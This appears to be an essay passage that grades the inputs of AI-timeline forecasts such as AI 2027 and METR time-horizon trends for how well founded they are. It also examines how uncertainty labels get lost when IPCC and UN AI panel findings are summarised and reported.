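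The forecasts have moved quickly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress much. They would count AI as reaching that level when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted the earliest date of the group, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at only 50%.

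### Scoring five inputs

The scores below use the five criteria from the Dutch energy workshop, each rated from 0 to 4. A single scorer assigned them as an illustration, without a workshop. The last column of the table shows the grade a second competent scorer might reach.

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Theory | Grade | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
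| Past growth in training compute | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Doubling time of time horizons | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Time horizon needed for an automated coder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change in length from one doubling to the next | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Speed-up of AI progress from AI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each grade is the sum of the scores divided by 20.

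#### Past growth in training compute

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. As a NUSAP entry this is

4.5 times a year ±10% [0.7].

The proxy gets a 3 because the estimate covers many companies, while the AI Futures Model needs the compute of the leading one. The empirical basis gets a 2 because companies now rarely publish the figure, and analysts have to derive it from data such as the number of chips and the length of a training run. The method is widely accepted (3), and spending on chips provides a rough independent check (3). The theory is partial (3) because it describes how companies used more chips, faster chips and longer runs, but not how long they can continue.

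A second scorer might give the proxy and the validation a 2 each. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, called its input series "somewhat rough" in August and said nobody had updated them since December.

The grade applies to past growth. Someone who enters 4.5 for 2028 is forecasting investment and chip production, and that number needs its own grade, probably a much lower one.

#### The doubling time of time horizons

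METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete. Its staff pay skilled people to do software tasks and record how long they take, then run an AI system on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes people time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is h. Its 80% horizon is the t at which p is 0.8, which works out as h · 0.25^(1/β). The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and an AI system usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would.

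In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of the measure with 228 tasks. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161, so the entry is

130 days ±20% [0.6].

The proxy score is 2 because METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, unlike most work at a company. METR found that AI does much worse when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with the ones OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

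The empirical basis gets a 3. METR measures success directly, but the sample of long tasks is small, and people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The method also gets a 3. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

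Validation gets a 3 because METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work. A second scorer might give validation a 1, because Naam reports that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Theory gets a 1 because nobody has a good explanation of why the horizon should grow exponentially.

The ±20% doesn't account for the choice of starting year. METR gets a doubling time of 89 days starting in 2024 and 196 days starting in 2019, both outside the interval. Part of the recent speed-up may also come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that easy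 stretch in 2024 and early 2025, when the doublings seemed to speed up.

This input could also lose its good grade. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The title of its November update describes the same difficulty: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

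#### The time horizon needed for an automated coder

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon from three years to one, at 80% success, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had been unsure whether a month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Using those as the ends of the range gives

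1 year of work (1 month to 100 years) [0.2].

The proxy gets a 1 because a horizon on tidy test tasks is only weakly related to replacing a staff of programmers. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. The empirical basis is an educated guess (1), and the method is in effect one too (1). Validation gets a 0 because nobody has yet seen an automated coder to check the value against. The theory is preliminary (1). A stricter scorer would give both the method and the theory a 0.

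#### How much each doubling shortens the next

If every doubling takes as long as the one before, the horizon grows exponentially. The original *AI 2027* model also allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so the factor was 0.9. The AI Futures Model calls this factor the doubling difficulty growth factor and lets users set it above or below 1. The entry used here is

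0.9 per doubling (0.8 to 1.1) [0.1].

The range is as much of a guess as the 0.9. There is an argument for some value below 1. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must bend upwards at some point. But the argument doesn't establish when or how sharply the curve bends, so the theory gets a 1. The proxy also gets a 1, because the past trend gives only a little information about tasks much longer than any METR has used. The other scores are 0, because 10% is a round number that somebody chose.

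A second scorer could give the empirical basis and the method a 1 each because doublings have been faster since 2024. In METR's original paper of March 2025, however, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity in finite time.

#### The speed-up of AI progress from AI

AI already does some of the work of improving AI, and METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much difference it makes. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turn this into a speed-up due to AI of

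1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7.

They add that METR would not be surprised by a total of anywhere between 1.3 and 3, so the entry is

1.7 times (1.2 to 2.6) [0.3].

The index is a reasonable proxy for progress (2). The 1.9 comes from real test scores, but the 80% is a guess, and a product is only as well founded as its worst factor, so the empirical basis gets a 1. METR had no established method for dividing the credit between AI and everything else (1), and the theory is also at an early stage (1).

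The figure gets a 1 for validation because the check on it is weak. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double the pace of progress, and Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and both the tenfold estimate and the assumptions behind it are very uncertain.

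Outsiders can't score this input properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Someone who has seen that evidence might well give the empirical basis a 3, but readers would have to take the score on trust.

The speed-up after coding is fully automated is a separate and even more speculative input. The model's developers once gave a 90% range of 2 to 201 for how many times faster research would go with unlimited coding labour. This uncertainty hardly affects the forecast of when an automated coder arrives, but it greatly affects the forecast of what happens next.

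### A simple arrival date

The simplest forecast multiplies the number of doublings still needed by the time each one takes:

T = n · d, where n = log₂(H/h₈₀).

Here H is the required horizon, h₈₀ is the 80% horizon at the start and d is the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is a convenient starting point. Its 50% horizon is 320 minutes in METR's January figures. A β of about 0.6 is roughly right for this model and gives an 80% horizon of half an hour. To reach a working year of about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 4,000, or 12 doublings. At 131 days each, these take 1,572 days, so the automated coder arrives in March 2030.

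Even the starting point is uncertain. METR (2026) stresses that time horizons are imprecise and that its error bars should be taken seriously. For Opus 4.5, these originally ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January version narrowed the range to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, but starting from one end rather than the other still shifts the arrival date by nine months.

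To vary the other inputs, the formula needs two more terms:

T = (d/s) · (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r),

where s is the speed-up from AI and r is the factor by which each doubling changes the length of the next. When r is 1, the fraction is simply n.

Compute growth isn't in the formula, but it affects how fast the horizon doubles. Cotra estimates that software research would have to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, which implies that it normally accounts for half to two thirds of that progress. The table assumes that compute accounts for half. Each row changes one input and keeps the rest from the simple forecast, with doublings of equal length and no speed-up from AI.

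| Input | Values tried | Arrival of an automated coder | Difference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 5 to 4 times a year | January to May 2030 | 0.3 years | 0.7 |
| Doubling time | 107 to 161 days | May 2029 to March 2031 | 1.8 years | 0.6 |
| Required horizon | 1 month to 100 years | November 2028 to July 2032 | 3.7 years | 0.2 |
| Change in doubling length | 0.8 to 1.1 | July 2027 to July 2033 | 6.0 years | 0.1 |
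| Speed-up from AI | 2.6 to 1.2 times | July 2027 to June 2029 | 1.9 years | 0.3 |

On a diagnostic diagram, which plots influence against grade, these inputs would run almost in a line from the safe corner to the danger zone:

| | Higher grade | Lower grade |
|---|---|---|
| Large influence | | Change in doubling length; required horizon |
| Moderate influence | Doubling time | Speed-up from AI |
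| Small influence | Compute growth | |

The pattern partly reflects the ranges, since people try wider ranges for things they know less about. But only an implausibly narrow range would move the change in doubling length out of the danger zone. Lowering it from 1 to 0.9 is enough to bring the date forward from March 2030 to June 2028. The full model is even more sensitive to it. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this one parameter, out of 33, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

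Changing one input at a time also understates the total uncertainty. With the last four inputs all at their earliest values, the automated coder should have arrived in May 2026, and with all four at their latest it arrives in late 2043.

Almost all of the difference between the simple forecast and the authors' current one comes from the poorly founded inputs. With r at 0.9 and s at 1.7, the formula gives the end of May 2027, which is compatible with a superhuman AI researcher later that year. With both at 1, it gives March 2030. Using both of the earlier values also risks double counting. If AI is speeding up research, the doublings will get shorter for that reason alone, and a short series of measurements can't easily separate this from a tendency for longer horizons to double more easily.

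### Labelling the date

The simple forecast contains a guess that is easy to overlook. It assumes that every doubling takes the same time, which is a value of 1 for r, and that value is hardly better founded than 0.9. By the lowest-grade rule the forecast therefore gets the grade of r:

March 2030 (2027 to 2033) [0.1] {1,0,0,0,1}.

The pedigree scores are those of r, listed in the same order as in the table of scores. The rule was lenient for long products and is equally harsh here, but 0.1 seems about right for a date that moves by six years when someone changes their estimate of an unmeasured number.

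Agreement between methods might raise the grade. The AI Futures Project found that task length, the speed-up of programmers and revenue all gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. In a simple version of the speed-up method, he estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the amount by which the speed-up factor exceeds 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

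This result also depends heavily on guesses. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an April survey, while a METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thinks its estimate is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives April 2030.

Agreement between the three methods doesn't count for much, because they share the rest of the model and the same people chose the values for all of them. It is mostly evidence that they guessed consistently. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but Eli Lifland saw the results of the simple speed-up model before setting the speed-up values.

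In IPCC terms, the date belongs in case C, where authors know only an order of magnitude. Case D would require a defensible range, and the one from 2027 to 2033 depends on limits for r that have no basis in data. Case E, the probability of an event, requires high confidence. The evidence is limited because the decisive inputs are guesses, and agreement is low. Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, METR's simpler model has AI doing 99% of AI research in about 2032, and Naam thinks the trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Ratings this low rule out a confidence level, so the finding would read:

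"If nobody deliberately slows progress, AI will fully automate coding at a leading company within years rather than decades (limited evidence, low agreement)."

A traceable account would add that the date depends mainly on whether horizons get easier to double as they lengthen, and that nobody has measured this. The consequences of an automated coder are surely serious enough to justify presenting such a weakly supported finding.

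The measured trend can have a much stronger label. A careful author would widen the range so that it covers both the statistical error and the choice of starting year, and write:

"Between 2023 and late 2025, the time horizons of the best models on METR's software tasks doubled every three to five months (high confidence)."

Printed one after the other, the two sentences make it hard to mistake the forecast for a continuation of the measurement.

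Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher "will likely arrive" in 2027. A reader used to IPCC reports would take "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, backed by high confidence. Forecasters may give personal probabilities, and people making plans need them, but forecasters should say that these are judgements and, ideally, give the number.

### titotal's objection and the reply

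In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the original *AI 2027* model after working through its code. The main objection was that the model's early dates came from choices with little theory or data behind them, above all the superexponential curve. titotal suspected that *AI 2027* reached such a large audience partly because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous.

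The problem with the curve is easy to see from the formula. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even an infinite number of doublings takes only

d · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d.

With a first doubling of 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, in June 2029. Every finite horizon, even a million years, arrives before then, so the horizon an automated coder needs no longer matters much. The starting point hardly matters either. If the AI of November 2025 had been a thousand times worse, with a horizon of about two seconds, the arrival date would move by eight months, compared with more than three and a half years if all doublings took equally long. The arrival date therefore depends mainly on the shape of the curve.

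AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that the model had important limitations and a few errors. AI Futures Project corrected the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and the median date with Lifland's values moved from August 2027 to November 2029. It also paid titotal a $500 bounty. But the response defends giving a substantial probability to superexponential growth, and it rejects the idea that weakly grounded parameters made the exercise worthless. It argues that the alternative to a model is intuition, or "vibes", and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

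The AI Futures Model of December 2025 accounts for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, which the earlier model did not do properly, and treats computing power for experiments as a limit on research. With median values, these and other changes moved the date for a similar milestone from January 2027 to December 2031. The authors said that only some of the values were based on data and that the rest were intuitive guesses. In August 2026 they added the methods based on programmers' speed and revenue because, they said, the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement about superexponential growth.

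The reply is right that guesses are needed. A forecaster who refuses to choose a value for r is in practice using 1, and readers can dispute a guess of 0.9 only if it is published. But the reply doesn't fully answer titotal's complaint, which was partly about how the model looked to readers. An expert can find a guess published in a list of parameters, but most readers of a scenario see a date and a graph in which the measured points run smoothly into the projected ones.

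The dates have also moved back towards the original. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were going 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in November Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimates are right. So the flawed model's 2027 may prove more accurate than the corrected model's 2029. Even then, titotal's criticism would have been correct, because it concerned the reasons for the date.

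### What labels would have shown and missed

Labels would have made the central weakness visible from the start. With a 0.6 beside METR's doubling time and a 0.1 beside the 10% shortening, readers could have seen without opening the code that the line was less well founded after the last measured point than before it. A 0.1 beside the arrival date would have discouraged people from quoting it to the month. The later model was published with a general statement that some values are guesses, but this is less useful because readers can't tell which values it covers.

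Scoring the inputs might also have started the argument earlier, because scorers have to write down a reason for each score. They would probably be uncomfortable giving "a round number" as the reason for the input that matters most.

But labels on parameters would not have covered the choice of curve. A scorer given a list of numbers could have rated the 10%, the starting horizon and the required horizon without noticing that the equation makes the horizon infinite by a fixed date. A diagnostic diagram would have made things worse by moving the required horizon towards the harmless corner, even though that number was just as badly founded as before. With r at 0.9, changing the required horizon from a month to 100 years moves the arrival date by only one year instead of 3.7.

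Labels would not have caught the programming errors either. Johnson and titotal found them by reading the code and checking the model's behaviour, which scoring cannot replace. The corrections that followed from their work moved the median by 27 months, more than varying METR's doubling time across its whole range does in the simple forecast.

The analyst can label the curve by listing it as an assumption and scoring it with the matrix for assumptions. It would probably get a 2 for choice space, because there are a few serious alternatives, and a 2 for agreement among peers. It would probably get a 0 for sensitivity to the analyst's views, because people who expect AI to advance quickly tend to find the upward bend more natural. The analyst should also run the model with each curve and print the results side by side. In the simple forecast, the results are June 2028 if each doubling takes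 10% less time than the last, March 2030 if they all take the same time, and July 2033 if each takes 10% more.

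## Keeping the label attached when the number is reused

Printing the results for several curves side by side helps people who read the original scenario. But most people will see its date second-hand, in a summary, a news story or somebody else's chart. Writers who reuse the date nearly always keep the number but often drop the label.

### What journalists did with the IPCC's terms

The IPCC itself drops some labels, because its authors leave most low-confidence findings out of their summaries. It drops more when it addresses the press. Its September 2013 press release opened with the finding that humans were "extremely likely" to be the main cause of recent warming, but explained only in the closing paragraph that the phrase had a defined meaning.

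Collins and Nerlich (2015), in *How certain is ‘certain’?*, studied what journalists did next. They collected 1,906 English-language news items that mentioned the IPCC in the two weeks around the release, and closely read the 923 that discussed how certain its findings were:

| What the item did | Items | Share of the 923 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted at a scale, for example with "up from 90% in 2007" | 225 | 24% |
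| Explained that the terms had set meanings | 47 | 5% |
| Neither | 651 | 71% |

Collins and Nerlich found that only 14% of the 1,906 items conveyed a scale. This figure is a little unfair to the journalists, because many of the items did not discuss certainty at all. But by any count, hardly any journalists explained the terms. An earlier study by Painter, which they cite, found an explanation in 27 of 177 articles from six countries.

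The words were kept much more often than their definitions. "Extremely likely" appeared 449 times, 374 of them in quotation marks. Readers can tell from the quotation marks that somebody else chose the phrase, but not that it means a probability of at least 95%.

Even specialists can attach the wrong definition. In their study of news coverage from 2013, Collins and Nerlich explain the confidence terms with the odds from the IPCC's fourth assessment, such as about 8 out of 10 for high confidence, but the IPCC had dropped those odds in 2010. A journalist on a deadline could easily make the same mistake, so a label should say which edition of the scale it uses.

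Journalists also add doubts. Carbon Brief's *Manufacturing uncertainty* describes a study that counted 1,193 hedging terms, such as "speculative" and "controversial", in newspaper coverage of the IPCC. American newspapers hedged more when they covered the 2007 report, although the scientific consensus had become stronger. Some of this may reflect careful reporting. According to Collins and Nerlich, the same researchers found that American coverage had started to use "likely" and numerical ranges more often, as IPCC authors do. A term that reaches readers intact can still backfire. The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025) reports that IPCC wording can make predictions seem implausible.

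Keeping the calibrated terms takes writers some care but hardly any space. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, an article that compares two of the panel's summaries, prints every such term in italics, in both the text and the tables. This probably works best for a specialist outlet whose readers will accept a sentence explaining the italics.

### Caveats and headline dates

Whether readers ignore a caveat depends a lot on where authors put it. *AI 2027* included its doubts, but everyone who mentions the scenario repeats its title, which gives a year with no uncertainty range, and almost nobody repeats the caveats. People who defend AI forecasts often complain, usually citing this example, that authors make up some numbers, list a dozen caveats, and then get accused of claiming a rigour they never claimed. The complaint is partly fair, since the doubts were published.

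Critics reply that a title like "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder for readers to ignore. Even that range would have been too narrow. In one set of forecasts from the successor model, the 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence were more than a century apart for both Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

A story has to happen at some particular time, so setting one in 2027 is not the same as predicting that date. But readers can't be expected to work that out from the title. A subtitle such as "one of many possible timelines" would have been easy to add, whereas a twenty-year range would probably have lost the story much of its audience.

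### How the UN's panel on AI rates its findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC. Its 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026 without using a confidence or likelihood scale. They describe the whole text as a broad consensus in which no member has to endorse every point, so in effect every finding has the same label.

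The panel admits in plain words that the evidence is uneven or insufficient on seven subjects, including AI's effects on jobs. This list is useful, but it comes on page 45, long after the executive summary, and it doesn't include the pace of AI progress.

Plain words can work well if authors take enough care. The panel compares economic forecasts of less than 1% extra productivity over ten years with one in which output rises roughly tenfold, and explains that they differ because of their assumptions. This makes it clear that the figures are not measurements.

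The UN panel's statement about AI agents is much easier to misread. In the executive summary, the panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The next sentence adds that if this continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The phrase "one study" fairly signals that the evidence is narrow, but the measurement and the extrapolation have no separate labels. Only the word "if" separates them, so a journalist who cuts that clause is left with an unconditional prediction.

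The panel also doesn't mention a success rate in the summary or in the caption of the chart that shows the trend. METR, which did the study, usually gives its figure for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The panel adapted the chart from Epoch AI, which had used METR's data, so the summary is at least third-hand.

The chart gives a doubling time of 6.6 months, and one of 4.6 months for the period since October 2024, so "four to seven months" seems to combine an older, slower pace with a newer, faster one. Most readers will instead take it for an error range. Someone who expects the recent pace to continue should use the lower end, but an error range would not justify that choice.

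"Soon" is vaguer still. Starting again from Claude Opus 4.5 and its 50% horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, reaching a working week of 40 hours takes

log₂(2,400 / 320) = 2.9 doublings,

or 12 to 20 months, which gives a date between November 2026 and the summer of 2027. At 80% success the starting point is only about half an hour, so it takes 6.3 doublings, and the date moves to between the start of 2028 and the summer of 2029. The prediction may well be right, but METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons that long.

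With labels, the two sentences could read:

In measurements by one research group (medium-quality evidence), the length of software tasks that leading AI systems complete half the time has doubled every four to seven months since 2019, with the faster pace more recent.

If the doubling continues, they are projected to complete week-long tasks half the time by the summer of 2027 (low-quality evidence, because nobody knows whether the doubling will continue).

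This is longer than the original, but a writer who quotes either sentence alone will still quote a label.

A measurement can also be mistaken for a forecast. A week after the panel's report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised the panel for relying on evidence from AI developers and people close to them. They gave the doubling time as an example of a forecast, but it is a measurement. Only the next sentence in the summary is a forecast, so they criticised the measurement for the extrapolation made from it.

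### What changed between the details and the summary

Other claims in the UN panel's text changed on the way to its summaries:

| Subject | Detailed text | Summary text |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of work | Roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 | Over 60% of jobs in 2018 are new compared with 1945 |
| Automated laboratories | More than ten times as much data in materials research | More than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery |
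| Self-improving AI | One of several possible long-term developments | Where the field is ultimately heading |

These changes are small and don't look deliberate, but the summary of the jobs figure omits the country and changes "roughly" to "over". The change to the laboratory figure is worse, because a laboratory can produce ten times as much data without discovering materials ten times as fast. In NUSAP terms, the numeral stayed the same while the unit changed. A grade would not have prevented this, but a full entry that included the unit might have.

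Publicity can strengthen a claim further. The United Nations (2026) press release for the launch quoted Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, on how unequal institutions and skills could leave some countries with displaced workers and wider inequality. Gill called these realities "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the panel's job is to synthesise existing research, not to verify it, and it had written that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of AI's effects on the labour market.

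References don't solve the problem either, because a numbered reference shows where a claim came from but not how strong the evidence was or whether the cited authors had doubts. The panel repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, another large assessment, for instance when warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Yoshua Bengio is the first author of that assessment and co-chairs the panel, so readers should not count agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

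### Proposals for labels in AI assessments

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to present competing positions where its members disagree, and to use calibrated confidence language to show how strong the evidence is for each.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written before the panel existed, suggested that the experts' yearly report include all credible positions on an issue, partly to show readers how uncertain the issue was. Any government on a proposed 40-member council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority.

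Including all credible positions is a good idea, but the footnotes seem less useful as quality labels. A summary writer will drop them first. A government can also dissent because it dislikes a finding, so a footnote may reflect politics more than evidence.

The main argument against copying the IPCC's system is the time it takes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts the AI panel's yearly reports with IPCC assessments, which take six to seven years. The AI panel can also publish short briefs with less scrutiny. Rushed IPCC authors already apply the terms inconsistently, and a panel with only a year would probably do worse if it tried to label every sentence.

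The panel opens each of its seven subject areas with a main takeaway. Its members could rate the evidence and agreement for only those seven takeaways and any forecast in the executive summary, which would take perhaps a day or two of meetings. The first comprehensive report, which the United Nations expects in 2027, would be a good place to start.

### Low scores as ammunition

People who dislike a finding can use its low grade to dismiss it. A reviewer raised this concern about a 2005 paper on NUSAP, and the IPCC's experience lends it some support. When governments meet to approve IPCC reports, delegates sometimes use questions about the calibrated terms as a diplomatic tool. An AI company that opposes regulation could likewise quote the 0.1 beside a worrying forecast and ignore everything else.

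The best reply is that critics will find the weakness anyway. Keepin found the guesses in the IIASA energy scenarios with a pocket calculator, and titotal found those in *AI 2027* by reading the code. Both findings looked like exposures because the authors had not clearly marked the guesses. An author who has already printed the 0.1 has much less to lose when critics point out the weakness.

This works better against honest critics than against dishonest ones, who can quote the low grade and leave out the rest. Authors can make that harder by grading the alternative as well. Someone who rejects a 2030 date for an automated coder because it has a grade of 0.1, and proposes 2050 instead, also needs a value for the required time horizon and a shape for the curve. Those inputs will score about as badly. If the alternative has no grade, people may treat it as the safe default.

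A low grade also does not show in which direction a number is wrong. If the evidence for 2030 is poor, the true date could be earlier or later, so the grade does not support an opponent's argument that nothing will happen for decades.

Governments could make a similar mistake by acting only on well-founded findings. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to decide well but may get it too late to act. In a fast-moving field, requiring a minimum grade before acting would in practice mean waiting. A sensible policymaker considers what happens if the guess is right and how much it would cost to prepare, and uses the grade to decide whether to favor measures that are easy to reverse.

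The opposite misuse is to treat the score as a credential. A score of 0.6 looks like an instrument reading, even when one person assigned it in five minutes. A company could advertise a scenario as "assessed with NUSAP" although all the decisive inputs scored 0.1, and many readers would take the phrase as approval. Printing the reason for each score makes this misuse harder, because readers can see how much was guessed.

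### Authors who grade their own numbers

The people who know most about a number are usually the ones who produced it, and they have an interest in its grade. The obvious risk is that they grade it too generously, but some may prefer to grade everything low. If every input is scored 0.2, nobody can accuse them of overconfidence, but readers can't tell which numbers deserve trust.

The problem is especially awkward in AI because, according to the UN panel, AI companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Even scorers from outside a company can therefore depend on it for evidence.

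Morse and colleagues propose a compromise for the UN panel that would also suit a scoring workshop. They would exclude people with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee, but allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. In a workshop, people from AI companies could explain the evidence and answer questions, but only the outsiders would score.

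Scorers should also declare their interests. Tucker and colleagues list several existing practices, including the European Medicines Agency's searchable database of individual declarations and the confidential forms that an IPCC committee reviews. For an AI scenario, it would probably be enough to publish one line for each scorer, which should mention shares in AI companies and any public bets on when advanced AI will arrive.

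A cheaper safeguard is to print the authors' scores beside those of an outsider. Differences of 0.1 in either direction mean little, but a consistent pattern is informative. Suppose a scenario has 12 inputs and the two scorers never tie. If neither is more generous than the other and the differences are independent, the authors' grade will be higher on at least 10 of the 12 with a probability of

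(66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² = 0.02.

An author who gets that result should probably mark everything down, or at least explain why the outsider is wrong.

### What each remedy costs and prevents

| Remedy | Main cost | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label inside the figure | Minutes | Someone copies a chart without its caption | Someone redraws the chart or quotes the number in text |
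| Range as the headline | Less publicity | People quote a single date | Readers take a guessed range for a measured one |
| Outside scorers | Days of experts' time | Authors flatter their own numbers | Later writers drop the label |
| No numeral below a set grade | Less detail in the text | People quote a guess as a finding | Scorers nudge a grade over the line |
| Machine-readable label | Agreeing on a format | Modellers import a bare value | Journalists never open the file |

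Putting the label inside the figure gives the most benefit for the effort, because words in the caption or margin are lost when somebody crops the picture. An author can draw the measured part of a line solid and the projected part dashed, and write "measured" and "guessed" on the line itself. The chart should also state any condition that changes the meaning of the numbers, such as a 50% success rate.

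A range in the headline needs a label such as "our guess", because readers hardly treat a range as a warning. On its own, "2027 to 2033" looks like the result of a careful calculation. "Our guess is 2027 to 2033" is harder to misuse, although an editor can still delete the first three words.

Outside scoring takes a lot of expert time. The workshop on the Dutch energy model occupied 19 experts for two days, or 38 working days in total, not counting preparation. A small team could ask three outsiders to score only the inputs in the danger zone, which might take each of them an afternoon.

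Removing numerals below a set grade is the most drastic remedy and the only one that leaves no low-graded number to misquote. With a limit of 0.3, the AI scenario's text would give no figure for the required time horizon, the change in doubling length or the arrival date. The second scorer's grades would remove the same two inputs. The text would describe an automated coder as arriving within years rather than decades. The numbers should stay in the model's published list of inputs, where critics can still dispute them.

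The limit also tempts authors to inflate their scores. An author who wants to print a date with a grade of 0.2 needs only two more points out of 20 to reach 0.3. Honest scorers can easily differ by that much, so cheating would be hard to prove. A limit therefore works best when the authors do not do the scoring.

Unlike the other remedies, machine-readable labels help when somebody copies a parameter into a new model. The entry for the change in doubling length could have separate fields for the value (0.9), the unit (per doubling), the range (0.8 to 1.1), the pedigree (1,0,0,0,1), the reason, the scorer, the date and the edition of the matrix. A program could then print the weakest important input beside every result. Life cycle databases already store quality scores this way. The date matters more for AI than for most subjects because a validation score can be out of date within months.

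Authors can also check whether any of this worked. A month after publication, they could take a random sample of 100 articles that quote the number and count how many kept the label. The margin of error would be at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.1,

or 10 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell a label that most writers keep from one that hardly anyone does, and the work would take about a day.
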